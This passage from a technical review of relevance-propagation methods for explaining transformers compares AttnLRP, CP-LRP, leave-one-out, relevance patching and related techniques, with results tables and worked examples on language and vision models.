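| Small | 50.7 → 53.5 | 45.1 → 47.9 | 10.5 → 9.1 | 9.8 → 8.5 | 50.0 → 51.7 |
| Tiny | 43.8 → 50.1 | 37.5 → 42.6 | 2.8 → 3.6 | 2.5 → 3.2 | 52.9 → 55.9 |

Adding position relevance helped in every test that removed the least relevant pixels first, but in only three of the six that removed the most relevant first. This fits the example heatmaps, in which AttnLRP concentrates on a few patches, such as a bird's beak, while position relevance spreads over the whole object. A map that covers the whole object is good for identifying pixels the model doesn't need, but not necessarily better for finding the patches that decide the class. Covering the whole object also raises segmentation scores.

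For language models, the researchers reused the tests of Ali and colleagues, which restore or remove tokens in order of relevance. They also tested a "position only" version, which leaves out ordinary token relevance. The table shows selected results, where "error" means the squared change in the model's output scores.

| Model, task and measure | AttnLRP | Position only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
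| LLaMA 2 7B, reviews: activation, restoring (higher is better) | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, reviews: error, removing (lower is better) | 6.548 | 6.823 | 6.325 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, reviews: error, restoring (lower is better) | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, reviews: error, removing (lower is better) | 4.030 | 3.947 | 4.082 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, multiple choice: activation, restoring (higher is better) | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
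| LLaMA 3 8B, multiple choice: error, removing (lower is better) | 68.856 | 63.141 | 63.424 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, next word: activation, restoring (higher is better) | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, next word: error, removing (lower is better) | 42.003 | 40.800 | 40.735 |

The combined method usually did better than AttnLRP, though it did slightly worse on the Tiny-LLaMA test that removes tokens from reviews. The 51.41% improvement that Bakish and colleagues report for Tiny-LLaMA came from the position-only version. The combined method reduced the error by 39%.

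Surprisingly, the position-only map performs about as well as AttnLRP, but its name is misleading for rotary encoding. The relevance of a rotation is half the relevance of the query and key it rotates, and both depend on the token's content. The map is therefore a sum of the positive query and key relevance from all layers. Its performance suggests that the query–key path contains useful information, which supports propagating relevance through it in general, but doesn't isolate the effect of word order.

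Part of the improvement may also come from how the method adds up relevance across layers. When it did not collect positive relevance separately in each layer, its activation score on LLaMA 2 fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. Summing the positive relevance of AttnLRP's queries and keys over the layers in the same way, without the position rules, would show whether those rules themselves matter.

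### The cost of custom rules

A full backward pass takes little computation but a lot of programming, because every operation needs a rule and a developer has to install those rules in each model. LXT, the library for AttnLRP, supports seven model families. According to its list of supported models, relevance in Qwen 3 is skewed toward the first token, and contrastive explanations are recommended for GPT-2. Arras and colleagues used contrastive explanations, and AttnLRP still performed worse than CP-LRP in their tests.

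Arras and colleagues simplified the installation. They showed that AttnLRP's softmax rule is the same as gradient × input, so the softmax needs no special code. To split a product equally, the program computes

$$\tfrac12 ab+\text{detach}\left(\tfrac12 ab\right).$$

The result is still $ab$, but only half of it passes a gradient back. On an A100 or V100 graphics card, this version ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as LXT's explicit rules on BERT base, and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* now also recommends a gradient-based implementation for ordinary use. That implementation still has to replace parts of the model's code at run time, so supporting a new architecture takes additional work.

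Memory can also limit LRP. Achtibat and colleagues could not run it on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 at its full context of 4,096 tokens using four 40-gigabyte graphics cards, though slower perturbation methods fit in memory.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, a system designed to remove the model-specific code. Deep learning software already records each calculation as a graph of basic operations, such as additions and matrix products, to compute gradients. DynamicLRP attaches an LRP rule to each type of operation instead of each type of layer, so a new architecture needs no new code if all its operations already have rules.

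The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients, and LRP sometimes needs others. The gradient of $a+b$ is 1 for both inputs, so the software doesn't keep $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the missing ones. It then divides the relevance and carries it through the operations it has already passed. Residual connections can cause a deadlock, in which a branch needs a value from beyond a node that can't be processed until it receives relevance from that branch. The algorithm resolves this by temporarily searching ahead out of order.

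DynamicLRP has rules for 47 kinds of operation, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including speech models and Mamba, a language model without attention. But coverage means only that a rule exists. For sums, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance by absolute size, so residual branches of 10 and −9 get 53% and 47%. This keeps the shares from exploding, but it credits a branch that lowered the score, as in the counterexample by Bach and colleagues. Nishankar and colleagues found that rules can also run without errors in an unfamiliar architecture while failing, unnoticed, to conserve relevance. More code would not remove every barrier. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that AttnLRP gave no interpretable maps for two models of brain signals, and attributes the failure in one partly to a step that replaces continuous values with discrete codes.

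Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness on four of their models. On ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 for the area between the masking curves. DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images per second and AttnLRP 6.0, but DynamicLRP used 1.6 gigabytes of memory and AttnLRP 0.96. For this test, they set DynamicLRP to skip the softmax and send relevance only through the final product in attention, so its matching score comes from a restricted form of propagation. They used AttnLRP's attention rules on only one of the transformers they tested, Flan-T5-large, where the most relevant token fell within the correct answer in 95.06% of cases.

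## Testing value-only propagation against leave-one-out

The simplest way to measure an input's contribution is to remove it, run the model again and record how much the output changes. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* uses this procedure, called leave-one-out, to evaluate CP-LRP and AttnLRP. CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on short film-review sentences, but the two were almost equal on full-length reviews.

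### What leave-one-out measures

The leave-one-out score of input $i$ is

$$\text{LOO}_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text or image without that input. A positive score means that the input raised the output. Nobody has to decide how to divide relevance in a product or a softmax, because the score depends only on the model's outputs. The drawback is cost, since every input requires another forward pass. A text of 512 tokens takes 513 passes, whereas LRP takes one forward and one backward pass. LRP would be a cheap replacement if its scores reliably matched.

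Leave-one-out can mislead when inputs are redundant. Suppose a review contains the words "superb" and "moving", and the model outputs 1 if it sees at least one of them and 0 otherwise. Removing either word changes nothing, so both get a score of 0, although together they produce the entire output. When inputs interact, the scores can instead add up to more than the output. If the model outputs 1 for "not bad", −1 for "bad" alone and 0 for "not" alone, leave-one-out gives 2 to "not" and 1 to "bad", for a total of 3. LRP divides the output of 1 between the two words, so it can't reproduce these scores. A mismatch with leave-one-out is therefore not necessarily an error in LRP.

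Shapley values handle both cases better because they average the effect of removing an input over all combinations of the other inputs. If an empty text scores 0, they give each word 0.5 in the first example, and give 1 to "not" and 0 to "bad" in the second. They take even more computation, so researchers usually estimate them from samples. Nishankar and colleagues compared such estimates for image segments with the relevance from HiLRP, which follows only the value path in attention. On the Swin-T model, HiLRP's rank correlation with the Shapley estimates was 0.53, about the same as Grad-CAM's (0.52) and well above that of Integrated Gradients (0.19). The comparison did not include AttnLRP.

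### Two ways to group a product

Two programs that return the same output for every input have the same leave-one-out scores, a property called implementation invariance. This is a reasonable requirement for explanations of a model's behavior, since otherwise a programmer could change the explanation without changing what the model does. Sundararajan and colleagues showed in 2017 that LRP can violate it when two equivalent networks arrange their ReLU operations differently. Later researchers found a similar problem with BatchNorm, a normalization layer common in image networks, and solved it by merging that layer into the one before it, but this fix doesn't cover the products in attention.

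*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* shows that AttnLRP's equal split of products also violates invariance. For example, a program can compute 2 · 3 · 4 = 24 in different orders. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, the final step is 6 · 4, so the 6 and the 4 get a relevance of 12 each. The 6's relevance is then split equally between the 2 and the 3, which get 6 each. If the program multiplies 3 by 4 first, the final step is 2 · 12, so the 2 gets 12, and the 3 and the 4 get 6 each.

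| Input | Relevance in (2 · 3) · 4 | Relevance in 2 · (3 · 4) | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Setting any of the numbers to zero makes the product zero, so leave-one-out gives all three the same score under both groupings.

The same choice exists in linear attention, a variant without the softmax. Its output is $QK^TV$, which a program can compute as $(QK^T)V$ or as $Q(K^TV)$. AttnLRP gives half the relevance to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys with the first grouping, but gives half to the queries with the second. Programmers usually choose the grouping for speed, and that choice would also change the explanation. For 196 tokens with vectors of 32 numbers, $QK^T$ has 38,416 entries and $K^TV$ has 1,024.

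The researchers checked this with two small linear-attention networks that had the same weights but used different groupings. Both classified handwritten digits with about 85% accuracy, using images shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels with one token per pixel. The AttnLRP maps of the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, while leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients each gave identical maps for both. But giving identical maps did not guarantee agreement with leave-one-out. Integrated Gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, while AttnLRP had 0.07 on one network and −0.07 on the other.

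These low values may partly result from how the researchers normalized the maps. They divided each map by its sum so that its scores added up to one. Dividing by a negative sum reverses the sign of every score, which also reverses the sign of the correlation unless the other map's sum was negative too.

CP-LRP was not part of this check, but it should pass. With queries and keys held constant, the output is linear in the values, so the values get all the relevance under either grouping.

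The argument applies directly only to models with linear attention, such as EfficientViT. In BERT or LLaMA, the softmax comes between the two products, so the program has to compute $QK^T$ first. The violation shows that equal splitting is partly arbitrary, but it doesn't explain errors in ordinary transformers.

### Agreement with leave-one-out on BERT

The main experiment used two BERT-base models, one fine-tuned on short sentences from SST and the other on full reviews from IMDB. For each text, the researchers masked one token at a time so that no other token could attend to it, and recorded the change in the predicted class's score. They then computed the Pearson correlation between these leave-one-out scores and the tokens' relevance, and averaged it over each dataset. A correlation of 1 would mean that relevance is an increasing linear function of the leave-one-out score.

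They also ran perturbation tests, once removing the least relevant tokens first and once removing the most relevant first. The gap in the table is the first result minus the second, so a larger gap is better. On IMDB, they removed tokens in blocks of 16 to save time. Gaps are not comparable between the two datasets.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
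| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP's correlation with leave-one-out scores is more than twice AttnLRP's. But at 0.52, it accounts for only about 27% of the variation in those scores, so CP-LRP is not a substitute for removing tokens. On IMDB, the two correlations differ by 0.01. The paper's introduction states that CP-LRP lags behind in perturbation tests, but this is true only on SST.

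Leave-one-out did badly in the perturbation test on IMDB, with a gap less than half that of either LRP method. It is therefore a questionable standard for long texts. A review of several hundred words usually expresses its opinion more than once, so removing one word changes little, as with "superb" and "moving". Most scores are then close to zero, and small random differences between them can lower the correlation. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a similar effect for Integrated Gradients on two language models. The correlation between attribution and the effect of removal was lower when the researchers counted every token, and they suspect that noise among the many tokens with low attribution caused this.

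### Results by layer

To find where the methods differ, the researchers started from AttnLRP and switched some layers to CP-LRP's treatment of attention. The table shows some of the results.

| Layers that skip the softmax | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 1–9 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 6.41 |
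| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 10–12 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 6.72 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 2–12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, most of the improvement comes from the second half of the network. Skipping the softmax in layers 7 to 12 alone gives a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than skipping it everywhere. Among single layers, layer 10 helps most, raising the correlation to 0.32, while layers 1 to 3 make almost no difference.

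The researchers conclude that skipping the softmax helps most in middle and late layers. The IMDB results support this only for the middle layers. Skipping it in layer 9 gives the highest correlation of any single layer, 0.28, but skipping it in the last two layers lowers the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20. The same change raises the perturbation gap from 6.36 to 6.67. The two measures therefore give opposite results for the same layers of the same model, so differences between models can't be the only reason studies of these methods reach different conclusions.

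AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 in the SST perturbation test is too small to mean much. Skipping the softmax in layers 2 to 12 gives a gap of 0.98, and also skipping it in layer 1 reduces this to 0.79. Since one early layer can change the result by 0.19, AttnLRP's lead may well be due to chance, and the paper gives no error estimates that would help rule this out.

### Why the softmax rule might hurt

The paper suggests two possible reasons. The first is that equal logits produce uniform attention by default, so LRP spreads relevance evenly over inputs that may not matter. This doesn't fit AttnLRP well, because its softmax rule multiplies by the logit and so assigns no relevance to logits of zero. The second, more convincing reason is that AttnLRP approximates the softmax by its slope at the current logits, whereas deleting a token is a large change.

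A single head shows what can go wrong. Let token $j$ have logit $z_j$, attention weight $A_j$ and a one-dimensional value $v_j$, and let the head's output $o$ be the score. Deleting the token spreads its attention over the others, which gives

$$\text{LOO}_j=\frac{A_j}{1-A_j}\,(v_j-o).$$

The score is positive if the token's value is above the average output and negative if it is below. CP-LRP gives the token $A_jv_j$, without comparing it with the average. If the keys are computed from the tokens without a bias, AttnLRP gives

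$$\tfrac12A_jv_j+\tfrac14z_jA_j(v_j-o).$$

The second term comes from the softmax and contains the right comparison, but multiplies it by the logit, so a negative logit reverses the comparison's sign. This can happen even when the output stays the same. For example, if three tokens have values of 3, 2 and 1 and equal logits, each gets a third of the attention, so the output is 2 whether the logits are all 4 or all −4.

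| Value | Leave-one-out | CP-LRP | AttnLRP, logits of 4 | AttnLRP, logits of −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.50 |
| Correlation with leave-one-out | | 1 | 1 | −1 |

CP-LRP's scores do not show that the last token lowers the output, but they still rise in step with the leave-one-out scores, and a constant offset does not affect the correlation. With logits of 4, AttnLRP correctly gives the last token a negative score, but with logits of −4 it ranks the tokens backward. This could matter in several middle and late layers, where the researchers observed flatter attention, but they did not report the logits, so it is only a possible explanation for the results on BERT.

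The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax, because switching a layer to CP-LRP also ends AttnLRP's halving of relevance on the value path. One could separate the two effects by keeping the halving but discarding the relevance that would go through the softmax. If the correlation on SST stayed near 0.22, the product rule would be responsible for the low correlation, rather than the softmax.

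A preprint version of *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* suggests fixing both problems by giving a larger part of the attention block a single propagation rule. The researchers did not develop such a rule.

### Perturbation tests that favor AttnLRP

About half of the advantage that Achtibat and colleagues found for AttnLRP on LLaMA 2 and Mixtral came from gates and routing, which BERT doesn't have. A later test on GPT-2 small, which also lacks gates, favored AttnLRP too. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) set the input vectors of 300 sentences to zero in order of relevance and measured the area between the two removal curves. AttnLRP scored 0.066, CP-LRP 0.049 and a random order −0.001.

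The same study includes a case in which the query–key path should matter. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", GPT-2 small answers "Alice". Earlier research had found that some heads respond to the repeated name and change the queries of other heads, which then avoid copying it. The researchers applied both methods to the repeated name's score minus the correct name's score. The second mention of the repeated name received 26.2% of all positive relevance under CP-LRP, as if it still strongly supported its own repetition, and 2.1% under AttnLRP. In control sentences without a repeated name, a name's relevance for predicting itself was 73.9% under CP-LRP and 54.5% under AttnLRP. Both methods therefore reflect the suppression, but AttnLRP does so more fully. This fits the known mechanism, though the researchers point out that there is no ground truth for the percentages.

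For the 60 language model failures mentioned earlier, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* counted how many top-ranked tokens the researchers had to mask before the model dropped its wrong answer. The average was 1.7 for AttnLRP, 2.0 for CP-LRP and 3.7 for a plain gradient method.

These results can all be correct because the tests measure different things. Perturbation tests use only the ranking of the tokens, while the Pearson correlation also depends on the size of the scores. If leave-one-out scores three tokens 3, 2 and 1, a method that scores them 30, 2 and 1 has a perfect ranking but a correlation of only 0.88. Perturbation tests also remove many tokens together, so they can detect redundant words that leave-one-out misses.

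The two studies also removed tokens differently. Achtibat and colleagues replaced a token's vector with zeros, which leaves a position that can still attract attention, whereas the leave-one-out study blocked attention to the token entirely. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) shows how much such choices can matter. Gradient-based methods that ranked model components well when the researchers swapped in activations from another input did much worse when they set the components to zero. With components set to zero, AttnLRP far outperformed expected gradients, a gradient-based method.

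The label "CP-LRP" can refer to different methods. Arras and colleagues note that early implementations of the 2022 method applied LRP rules only inside attention blocks, not to the activation functions in feed-forward networks. In the leave-one-out study, switching every layer of AttnLRP to value-only propagation gives exactly the scores listed for CP-LRP, so its versions of the two methods apparently differ only in attention.

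The AttnLRP team does not seem to have published a reply, and nobody seems to have repeated the leave-one-out comparison on a larger language model. A similar comparison on vision transformers might not separate the methods at all. Nishankar and colleagues tested Faithfulness Correlation, a common measure of how well relevance matches the effect of masking, on 118 combinations of model and explanation method. All the averages lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores for individual images typically varied by 0.23. They attribute this to the models' robustness, since masking even an important region barely changed the output. In a separate ablation, AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 29% of the relevance, compared with 82% for the value-only rule, but the softmax rule located objects better on ViT-B.

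## Relevance at selected heads and components

Researchers can also let relevance through only some attention heads, or stop it at internal components and score those instead of the inputs. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* kept only heads that track grammar or word position, but heads picked at random did almost as well. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) scored internal components. In most of the models they tested, the scores closely matched the effect of changing each component.

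### Selecting heads by linguistic role

The head selection uses two of the three roles that Voita and colleagues found in translation models, syntactic and positional, and applies similar tests to each dataset. A head counts as syntactic if it passes the test for one of four grammatical relations: a verb and its subject, a verb and its direct object, a word and its adjective, or a word and its adverb. For example, if subjects come directly before their verbs 35% of the time, a head's largest weight must link the two more than 45% of the time. For positional heads, the threshold is 80%, instead of the 90% that Voita and colleagues used.

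The method produces a mask with one entry per head, which is zero for every head without a role. The mask depends on the dataset and the model, but not on the sentence or the class. In each block, the method multiplies the heads' relevance by the mask and rescales the remaining relevance to the original total. Suppose four heads have relevances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the last two have a role, one syntactic and one positional. The mask discards 0.7, and rescaling turns the remaining 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.67 and 0.33. The total is again 1, so the final map appears to account for the whole score, even though most of the relevance in this block came from heads that the mask removed.

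To combine the blocks, the method multiplies their gradient-weighted matrices as transformer attribution does, with the masked relevance in place of the full relevance.

### Random heads as a control

The researchers tested the method on BERT-base with five classification datasets. SST-2, IMDB and Yelp contain reviews. For MNLI, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, and for QQP, whether two questions are duplicates. The table shows the average drop in the predicted class's probability after masking the most relevant tokens, so a higher score is better. The row for random heads averages the results from five random masks, each keeping as many heads as the linguistic mask.

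| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | MNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LRP | 0.336 | 0.288 | 0.163 | 0.131 | 0.438 |
| Raw attention | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.376 | 0.135 | 0.447 |
| Partial LRP | 0.396 | 0.370 | 0.401 | 0.136 | 0.445 |
| Gradient-based method of Chefer and colleagues | 0.423 | 0.384 | 0.404 | 0.144 | 0.447 |
| Random heads | 0.432 | 0.387 | 0.426 | 0.142 | 0.448 |
| Heads chosen by role | 0.438 | 0.392 | 0.434 | 0.148 | 0.451 |

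Partial LRP beat full LRP on all five datasets and raw attention on four, much as it had on images. Choosing heads by role gave the highest score on every dataset. On a second measure, change in log probability, ATTCAT did better on Yelp (−2.034 against −1.898; lower is better).

The selected heads have only a small lead over random heads. On SST-2, IMDB and Yelp, the lead is less than twice the standard deviation among the random masks, so a lucky random mask could match it. When the researchers added excluded heads back at random on SST-2, the score fell until it matched that of the gradient-based method, so dropping heads does help. But random masks achieved 0.009 of the 0.015 improvement over the gradient-based method on this dataset, even though they discard heads with a linguistic role at the same rate as heads without one. The researchers attribute the gain to removing irrelevant information,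 which can't explain why random masks achieved most of it on SST-2.

Further ablations also give little support to the choice of roles. The SST-2 score stayed at 0.438 without the positional heads and was 0.437 without the syntactic heads. On IMDB and Yelp, the mask kept only a few heads because few in those models had a single clear role.

The largest reported gains come from question answering on SQuAD, where the score is the overlap between the 20 most relevant tokens and the answer text. With BERT on SQuAD v1, the method scored 52.97, compared with 36.33 for raw attention. This comparison includes no random masks or other LRP methods, so it can't show whether the head selection caused the gain.

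### Whether the mask assumes the answer

Choosing heads by linguistic role limits what the explanation can reveal. The mask omits heads that attend to rare words, the third role Voita and colleagues identified, even though LRP had ranked one such head far above the others in its layer. If a review classifier relied on such a head, the masked map would leave out that head's contribution and give its share of the relevance to other heads. The researchers also left out some grammatical relations, partly because explanations based on them could confuse readers. This is a reason to expect more plausible maps rather than more faithful ones.

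The method assumes less than it would if it selected words directly. A head that links verbs to their objects can carry relevance to any verb or object, and the masking test measures changes in the model's output without reference to grammar. The test could have shown that linguistic roles are a good guide to which heads matter, but random heads did almost as well, so it provides little evidence for this.

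### Activation patching and relevance patching

A more direct way to find out which components matter is to change them one at a time. Activation patching runs the model on an original prompt but replaces one component's activation with the activation it had on a second prompt. If $x$ is the original prompt, $x'$ the second prompt and $L$ some measure of the output, the effect of component $n$ is

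$$c(n)=L\bigl(x\mid n\leftarrow n(x')\bigr)-L(x),$$

averaged over many pairs of prompts. This takes a separate run of the model for every component, which is slow for a network with thousands of them.

Attribution patching approximates the effect with a gradient. It multiplies the change in the component's activation by the slope of the output at the original activation:

$$\hat c(n)=\bigl(n(x')-n(x)\bigr)^{T}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}.$$

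Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for all components. The approximation is poor when the output curves strongly between the two activations.

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps this formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from LRP, which is a component's relevance per unit of activation. In practice, $\rho$ is a gradient computed with some quantities treated as constants, as in the method of Ali and colleagues. RelP holds LayerNorm's scale and the gates of GELU and similar activation functions constant. In models with gated feed-forward networks, it also splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors, as AttnLRP does.

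LayerNorm shows why this can help. Suppose a component outputs (3, 1) on the first prompt and (1, 3) on the second, and $L$ is the first coordinate after LayerNorm. LayerNorm turns (3, 1) into (1, −1) and (1, 3) into (−1, 1), so patching in the second output changes $L$ by −2. But a small change to (3, 1) has no effect, because LayerNorm maps any two different numbers to 1 and −1 in some order. The gradient is therefore zero, and attribution patching gives the component a score of 0. RelP keeps the scale at 1 and subtracts only the mean, which gives the correct −2. This estimate is exact because both vectors have the same spread. If the second prompt gave (2, 6), RelP's estimate would be −3, although the true effect would still be −2.

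### Why an intervention is the better check

Voita and colleagues supported their relevance scores only indirectly, through a separate pruning run in which the remaining heads could adapt to the loss of others. Patching leaves the model's weights unchanged and tests the same prompts that the scores explain. It also measures an effect for every component, so researchers can compare these effects directly with the relevance scores instead of asking whether both methods favor similar kinds of heads.

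But patching assigns an effect of zero to any component with the same activation on both prompts, however much the model depends on it. For example, if the prompts differ only in people's names, patching will miss a component that makes the model predict a name rather than another kind of word. Like leave-one-out, it can also miss redundant heads, because patching one of two may not change the output.

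### Agreement by model and component

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model has to name the person who receives something, as in the earlier sentences about Alice and Bob. The second prompt of each pair swapped the roles of the two people, and $L$ was the difference between the scores of the two possible names. The researchers patched the outputs of attention blocks, the outputs of feed-forward networks, and the residual stream, which is the token vector that residual connections carry from block to block.

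The table shows the Pearson correlation with activation patching. Each cell gives attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
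| Pythia 70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

RelP agreed better with activation patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 small, where both methods were above 0.96. The average gain was 0.44 for feed-forward outputs, 0.23 for the residual stream and 0.09 for attention outputs. Most of the gain for attention outputs came from GPT-2 large.

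The weakest results are for Qwen2 7B, the largest model in the test. Its correlation of 0.549 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the residual stream's effects. The smaller Qwen2 model reached 0.922 with the same rules, so the model family alone doesn't explain the drop. Size may be the cause, but one large model is not enough to establish that. If so, RelP would be least reliable where activation patching takes the most compute.

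These results don't show whether relevance should follow the query–key path. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list a rule that holds attention weights constant as an option for transformers, but they state in their appendix that they used no special rule for attention. RelP therefore sent the ordinary gradient through the softmax, and the improvement over attribution patching came entirely from the rules for other layers. This fits the results of Ali and colleagues, in which the LayerNorm rule also accounted for most of the improvement.

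A second experiment looked for circuits, which are small sets of components that produce a behavior together. The behavior was subject–verb agreement in Pythia 70M, and the components were features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break activations into more interpretable parts. If $C$ is the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\emptyset$ the model with every component set to its average activation, the score is

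$$\frac{L(C)-L(\emptyset)}{L(M)-L(\emptyset)}.$$

A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the full model. RelP's circuits scored about as well as those from Integrated Gradients, which needed ten integration steps. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance. When the circuits used neurons instead of features, it took about 1,500 to account for half of the performance, and RelP did somewhat better than Integrated Gradients.

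### Scoring components without a second prompt

RelP needs a suitable second prompt, which is easy to write for a template but hard to find for ordinary text. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. Its method, LTP, starts from the vector that the model's last layer uses to score the answer token and passes it backward through the network. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the vector that arrives there. On Llama 3.1 8B with passages from SQuAD v2, LTP took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for activation patching.

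By default, LTP assigns half the relevance in each head to the value path and a quarter each to the queries and keys, and it splits relevance equally at feed-forward gates. AttnLRP uses the same proportions, and LTP also adopts its softmax rule, so the two methods should give nearly the same scores. Jantsch and colleagues did not compare LTP with AttnLRP or RelP, so it is unclear whether LTP improves on them.

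They ranked all attention heads and feed-forward neurons, then measured the answer's probability as the number of top-ranked components varied, once keeping only those components and once setting them to zero. The score is the area under the first curve minus the area under the second, as a percentage of the full model's probability. The tasks were completing factual statements and indirect object identification (IOI). The simplest baseline ranks heads by the size of their activation, regardless of the answer.

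| Model | Facts, LTP | Facts, attribution patching | Facts, activation size | IOI, LTP | IOI, attribution patching | IOI, activation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 123.5 | 81.4 | 92.8 | 86.9 | 84.4 | 92.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 136.5 | 120.8 | 90.2 | 127.2 | 76.3 | 90.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 143.8 | 107.7 | 90.8 | 172.2 | 104.5 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 104.4 | 42.0 | 72.0 | 54.9 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
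| Qwen2.5 32B | 187.6 | 51.7 | 70.0 | 126.9 | 54.1 | 76.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 191.1 | 230.7 | 60.4 | 112.3 | 142.0 | 75.3 |

LTP was best in eight of the twelve tests. Attribution patching was best in both tests on GPT-2 Large, although in the RelP study its scores for that model's feed-forward outputs had almost no correlation with activation patching. The two studies scored different things, since LTP's test ranks single neurons by the effect of zeroing them, so a method that works well for one kind of component may not work well for another.

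A score above 100 means that the selected components gave the answer a higher probability than the full model does, because the ranking left out components that lowered that probability. Such a ranking is useful for finding components that raise an answer's probability, but a set that doubles it does not reproduce the model's behavior.

Jantsch and colleagues therefore also compared LTP with activation patching on all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, using 200 IOI prompts. The Pearson correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39. About 900 heads had almost no effect, and LTP ordered these differently from patching. LTP is therefore suitable for finding the few heads that matter but not for ranking the rest, which pruning would require. The RelP study reports only Pearson correlations, which a few large effects can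 dominate, so its high values could hide similar disagreement.

### Closing the query–key path for components

LTP's adjustable weights allow a direct test of value-only propagation. The table shows the total score on Llama 3.1 8B as the value path's share changes, with the rest split equally between queries and keys. The last column is for ranking words in IMDB reviews instead of components.

| Share of the value path | IOI, components | IMDB, words |
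|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.1 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 87.7 | 38.3 |
| 1 | 29.1 | 28.4 |

Closing the query–key path lowered the score by about two thirds for components but only a quarter for words. This makes sense for IOI, where some heads work mainly by changing other heads' queries and receive no relevance for this through the value path alone. The names in the sentence can still receive relevance through other heads. The figure for words is less certain, because the same default setting scored only 30.2 on IMDB in the study's main comparison, and the paper does not explain the difference.

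The gates in feed-forward networks mattered even more. Replacing the equal split with one that sends 90% of the weight through the gate and 10% through the other factor raised the IOI score from 87.7 to 153.4. Jantsch and colleagues still kept the equal split because it worked reasonably well everywhere.

LTP is also limited because it explains the answer's raw score rather than its probability. A head can make an answer more probable by lowering the scores of competing answers, but LTP assigns no relevance to this effect.

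### Attribution graphs for model failures

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* applied AttnLRP to mistakes that language models make on ordinary benchmarks. The researchers explained the difference in score between the first wrong token and a correct alternative. They then built a graph in which each node is a token's vector at one layer and each edge shows how much relevance passes between two nodes. A plain backward pass gives the nodes but not the edges, which would need one pass per node. Processing the nodes in batches of 16 cut the time for a 252-token prompt from 1.26 to 0.09 seconds.

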